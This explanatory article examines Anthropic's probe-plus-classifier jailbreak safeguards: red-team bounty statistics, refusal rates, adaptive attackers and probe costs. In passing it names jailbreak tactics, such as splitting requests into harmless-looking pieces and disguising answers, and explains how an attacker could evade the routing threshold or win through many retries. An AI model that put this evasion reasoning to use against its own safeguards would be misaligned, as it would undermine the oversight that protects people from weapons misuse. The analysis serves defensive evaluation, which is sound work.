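With MultiMax scoring, the same trained probe missed about half as many of the attacks rewritten as stories, which brought it close to Flash. It also flagged 12.75% of harmless security questions, up from 6.71% and close to Flash's 14.09%. So the activations contained evidence of harm in many of the stories, but the selected probe's scoring rule left their scores below the threshold. The results therefore don't show that probes in general have trouble with stories. Pro missed many more of the stories than Flash did, which suggests that the choice of model and prompt can matter as much as the choice between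 a probe and a text classifier.

Error rates like these can show that two detectors have different weaknesses, but not how often they miss the same text. The probe and Flash could both have missed anywhere from 0 to 89 of the 431 rewritten attacks. If their errors were independent, they would both have missed about 38. Averaging would also require a numerical score from Flash, which gave only yes-or-no answers in these tests. An operator could use the probability that Flash assigns to "yes", but would first have to check that it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones at a low FPR.

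## Testing the combined system with red-teamers and on real traffic

The comparisons so far used fixed sets of attacks. In live red-teaming, attackers can change their approach each time the system blocks them. Anthropic has published results from live tests of four successive systems, and only the last includes a probe.

### The production system

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its probe reads that model's activations. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the score crosses a routing threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the final score is

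$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

An attacker can evade the combined system by keeping the probe's score below the routing threshold for the whole answer, or by getting a score from one detector that is low enough to outweigh the other's.

### How the red-teaming worked

Anthropic gave red-teamers access to the guarded model and eight questions about CBRN weapons, and asked them for a single jailbreak that would work on all eight. The bounty grew with the number of questions answered, to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Participants reported how long each attack took to develop.

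Language models did the grading:

1. A model without safeguards answers each question.
2. A language model turns those answers into a rubric, which lists the key pieces of information.
3. Several further model calls check which of these the red-teamer's answer contains.
4. The answer counts as a success if it scores at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions. An attack that gets five complete answers therefore doesn't count, and neither does one that gets 45% of the detail on all eight. These cut-offs keep the number of high-risk vulnerabilities very small. Publishing the number of questions each submission answered would show much more clearly how close attackers came.

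Most attacks that beat the earliest of the four systems either split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces scattered through a longer text or had the model disguise its answer. These attacks can also make the answers worse. When the researchers tried two of them with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An attacker who gets past a classifier may therefore receive poor advice, which is why the rubric matters. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that others could do less damage to the answers.

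### Twenty-one vulnerabilities in four campaigns

| System | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
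| Probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The system with the probe has the lowest rate, and the paper calls its results the strongest of all the systems evaluated. The paper gives no intervals. Those in the table treat vulnerabilities as rare, independent events that follow a Poisson distribution. For the last system, the upper limit is the rate at which one vulnerability or none would turn up only 2.5% of the time. That happens when the expected number $\lambda$ satisfies

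$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)=0.025$$

so $\lambda$ is 5.57, or 0.028 per thousand queries. This is higher than the measured rate of the oldest system.

The oldest and newest systems can also be compared directly. Together they had 14 vulnerabilities, and the newest received a share $q=198/893$ of the queries, or about 22%. If both had the same true rate, the probability that at most one of the 14 would fall to the newest system is

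$$(1-q)^{14}+14\,q\,(1-q)^{13}\approx 0.15$$

If the two systems were equally robust, an advantage this large would therefore appear by chance about one time in seven. If red-teamers had made twice as many queries (396,000) and found only one more vulnerability, the probability would have been about 5%.

The cascade of two text classifiers is the better comparison for judging the probe, but the counts provide almost no evidence about which system is better. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the red-teamers found one in the system with the probe. A split at least this favorable to the probe would occur about half the time by chance. If the measured rates were the true rates, Anthropic would need roughly 6 million queries on each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, which is hardly practical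 with human red-teamers.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because queries aren't independent attempts. In the last campaign, red-teamers sent 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every 32 seconds. Many of these must have been small variations on the same idea or the output of scripts. The number of really different attacks was surely far smaller, and a few talented participants can change the count a lot.

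The number of queries also depends on a filter Anthropic used to exclude people using the program for other purposes. It counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A user just above this limit could still have sent mostly ordinary questions, and a more sensitive classifier would put more users above it.

The paper also notes that the one vulnerability in the last system took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the minimum tends to be shorter when more vulnerabilities are found. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take 2.3 hours on average. The mean discovery time for the text-only cascade was 33 hours, so these times are not evidence that the probe made the system slower to break. The paper warns that every measure except the rate per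 query depends strongly on the amount of red-teaming.

### What else changed between campaigns

Even a large, statistically significant difference between the oldest and newest systems could have causes other than the detectors. Before testing the text-only cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the previous questions and rubrics as samples. It also raised the maximum bounty, paid extra for answers with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail, and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Access no longer used up credits, which reduced misuse of the program.

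These changes could shift the counts in either direction. The sample rubrics may help attackers by showing what kind of detail a successful answer needs. Lower rewards for partial success may discourage people from submitting attacks that work on six questions, even though these would still count as high-risk vulnerabilities. If fewer people used the program for ordinary work, real attacks would make up a larger share of the queries and raise the measured rate.

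The last two campaigns followed the same revised protocol but differed in three ways. A probe replaced the smaller text classifier as the screen, the system began averaging two scores for escalated exchanges, and the protected model changed from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. No campaign tested the production system with only the probe removed.

The researchers argue that the choice of protected model matters little, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. They say this about the two oldest systems, which use only text classifiers. The argument is weaker for a system with a probe, because changing the protected model changes the activations that the probe uses.

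Anthropic could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning half of the red-teamers to attack Sonnet 4.5 guarded by the production system, and the other half to attack the same model with a text classifier as the screen. Both systems would be set to refuse the same share of ordinary traffic. For now, the best evidence that the probe improves robustness is the ensemble's lower attack success rate on fixed red-team exchanges. In the live campaigns, the lower-compute system was not obviously easier to break.

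### Universal jailbreaks

Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions with at least half of the unguarded model's detail. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier and none against either of the later systems. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 1.1 such jailbreaks on average, and none about a third of the time.

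Red-teaming that finds no universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. Participants in the text-only cascade's bounty program made 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, using considerable effort and automated tools. The production system has been tested with only about a third as many queries, so Anthropic is right to say only that no universal jailbreak has "yet" been discovered.

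The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute each evaluated several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges both institutes and the research organization FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of its system, but it doesn't report their results separately.

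### Refusals on real traffic

Anthropic ran the production system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored real conversations without acting on them. The refusal rates for the other three systems come from the first week after deployment.

| System | Compute (oldest system = 100) | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
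| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The compute saving is much larger than any plausible measurement error. It arises because the probe uses little compute and escalates only a small share of exchanges. The abstracts of the preprint and the ICLR 2026 conference version both lead with this system and give the same figures, a 40-fold reduction in compute and a 0.05% refusal rate.

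The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the original Constitutional Classifiers. But the 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, which Sharma and colleagues report wasn't statistically significant. The true increase could have been much smaller, so the 87% figure is very uncertain. Compared with Anthropic's newer implementation of the same two-classifier design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%, the drop is about a third.

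The production system refuses a larger share of queries than either of the two systems immediately before it. Its refusal rate is 39% higher than the text-only cascade's, a difference of 140 refusals per million queries. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference on commercial traffic, but the systems guarded different models in different months, and their users may have asked different questions. The probe may also be partly responsible, since it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the Haiku classifier did in earlier tests. A system that refuses more should also stop more attacks, so stricter filtering could account for some of the lower vulnerability rate.

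Anthropic's announcement describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are probably close, because almost all queries are harmless. A live system might also refuse slightly more than a shadow deployment suggests, because people often rephrase blocked requests and try again.

A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. The researchers found during development that infrastructure bugs could work as effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a Next Web article based on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes a much larger gap that came to light later. Anthropic first deployed models with its biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did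 not run on these contractor chats. A vulnerability rate from a bounty program would not reveal this kind of gap.

### Attackers who adapt

In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets a particular defense and uses its responses to improve the next attempt. Anthropic argues in its announcement that probes are harder to fool because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its output. This is plausible for attackers who can use only the model's public interface, since they can't see the activations or calculate how a change in wording would affect the probe's score. But the red-teaming tested the whole system, so we can't tell from it how hard the probe alone is to fool.

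Google DeepMind is more pessimistic, even though *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* states that its findings informed the deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper says its techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and cites work arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. The two companies' positions are compatible if a safeguard can make attacks harder without preventing a determined attacker from eventually succeeding.

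Much of the difficulty is that attackers can try repeatedly. If each variation on a jailbreak independently has a 1% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker who tries 200 of them has an 87% chance of at least one success. Improving the detector so that each variation has only a 0.1% chance lowers this to 18%, but an attacker who makes 2,000 attempts still has an 86% chance.

Operators can therefore gain a lot by limiting attackers' attempts. An account that triggers dozens of flags in an afternoon stands out even if each flag is weak evidence, and the operator can review or suspend it. Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, but that takes more effort. DeepMind's researchers see their probes as a supplement to measures aimed at users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists classifiers as one of several protections against chemical and biological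 misuse, alongside a bug bounty, threat intelligence, and rapid responses to new jailbreaks.

Automated red-teaming could make comparisons between detectors more reliable, because a program can attack every system with the same questions and effort. DeepMind reports early positive results from using AlphaEvolve, its program-search system, to improve adaptive attacks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison used the same eight questions and three generations of production classifiers. Automation still can't fully replace people, because a program may miss the kinds of attack a creative person would invent.

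### Probes in newer Claude models

By September 2026, Anthropic was using the same basic design against cyberattacks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. A separate LLM-based classifier then takes the probe's result into account when deciding whether to block the conversation. The probe screens for topic, as OpenAI's biology filter did, rather than for jailbreak attempts.

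Anthropic started the training data with a set of harmful cyber exchanges. It altered these to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, then repeatedly added attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible. Anthropic also uses linear probes to monitor traffic and find conversations for evaluation. To measure how often its safeguards block legitimate searches for software vulnerabilities, it sampled conversations that such probes had selected and had a language model grade them.

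On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handles it instead. A user with a harmless question still gets an answer, though from a weaker model, so the operator can tolerate more false alarms. Anthropic has therefore set a wide safety margin, and it acknowledges that the safeguards block some harmless work and trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

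The safeguards got the maximum score on Anthropic's own test of harmful cyber requests. This shows good coverage of known categories, but the test can't measure further improvement or predict how well the system will handle new attacks. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and describes breaking the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

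This is evidence that probes have remained useful in production, but it concerns cyber misuse. For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers as "smaller, automated AI systems" that send flagged requests to Claude Opus 5. That description fits a text classifier at least as well as a probe, so it doesn't show whether the design tested on CBRN content in 2025 is still used for biology. Vetted life scientists can get access to Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with some of these restrictions relaxed. This partly addresses false alarms on legitimate research.

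### Running a thousand probes at once

An operator might want separate probes for many kinds of misuse. On Gemma 3 27B, a thousand linear probes that each read every layer would take about 667 million operations per token, or 1.2% of the model's own compute, and would occupy about 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A thousand single-layer probes would add about 0.02% to the model's compute. These figures leave out the time spent moving activations and keeping scores for every open conversation, which the operator can measure only by testing the probes in real serving software.

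*GateWatch* provides such a test, although for a different kind of probe. Each probe checks whether a few sparse autoencoder features are active and combines the results using simple logic. For example, it might flag a text if either of two features is active and a third is not. The average probe uses 3.8 features and 3.5 logical operations, so a person can read the whole rule and notice when it relies on a shortcut in the training data.

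Running 1,000 of these probes together in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, preserved 97% to 98% of the original throughput. It also preserved 99.8% of the memory available for the key-value cache, which stores attention information from earlier tokens and limits how many conversations the server can handle at once. Most operators could accept this slowdown, but the test didn't directly measure the overhead of dense linear probes, which read every number in an activation.

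The readable rules were also slightly less accurate, averaging 80.5% across 24 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 81.7% for probes that used all 16,000 features of an autoencoder. The reported 99.98% reduction in memory is also relative to those larger probes, which need a whole autoencoder to produce their inputs, unlike an ordinary linear probe. An accuracy of 80% is far too low for blocking conversations at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so rules like these seem better suited to monitoring or a first screen.

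False alarms are likely to limit the number of probes before compute does. If 1,000 probes each flagged 0.05% of harmless exchanges independently, together they would flag about 39% of them. Keeping the combined rate at 0.05% would require each probe to flag only about one harmless exchange in 2 million. Real probes would overlap in what they flag, so the combined rate would be lower, but an operator who adds probes still has to raise the probes' thresholds or send flagged exchanges to a second stage.
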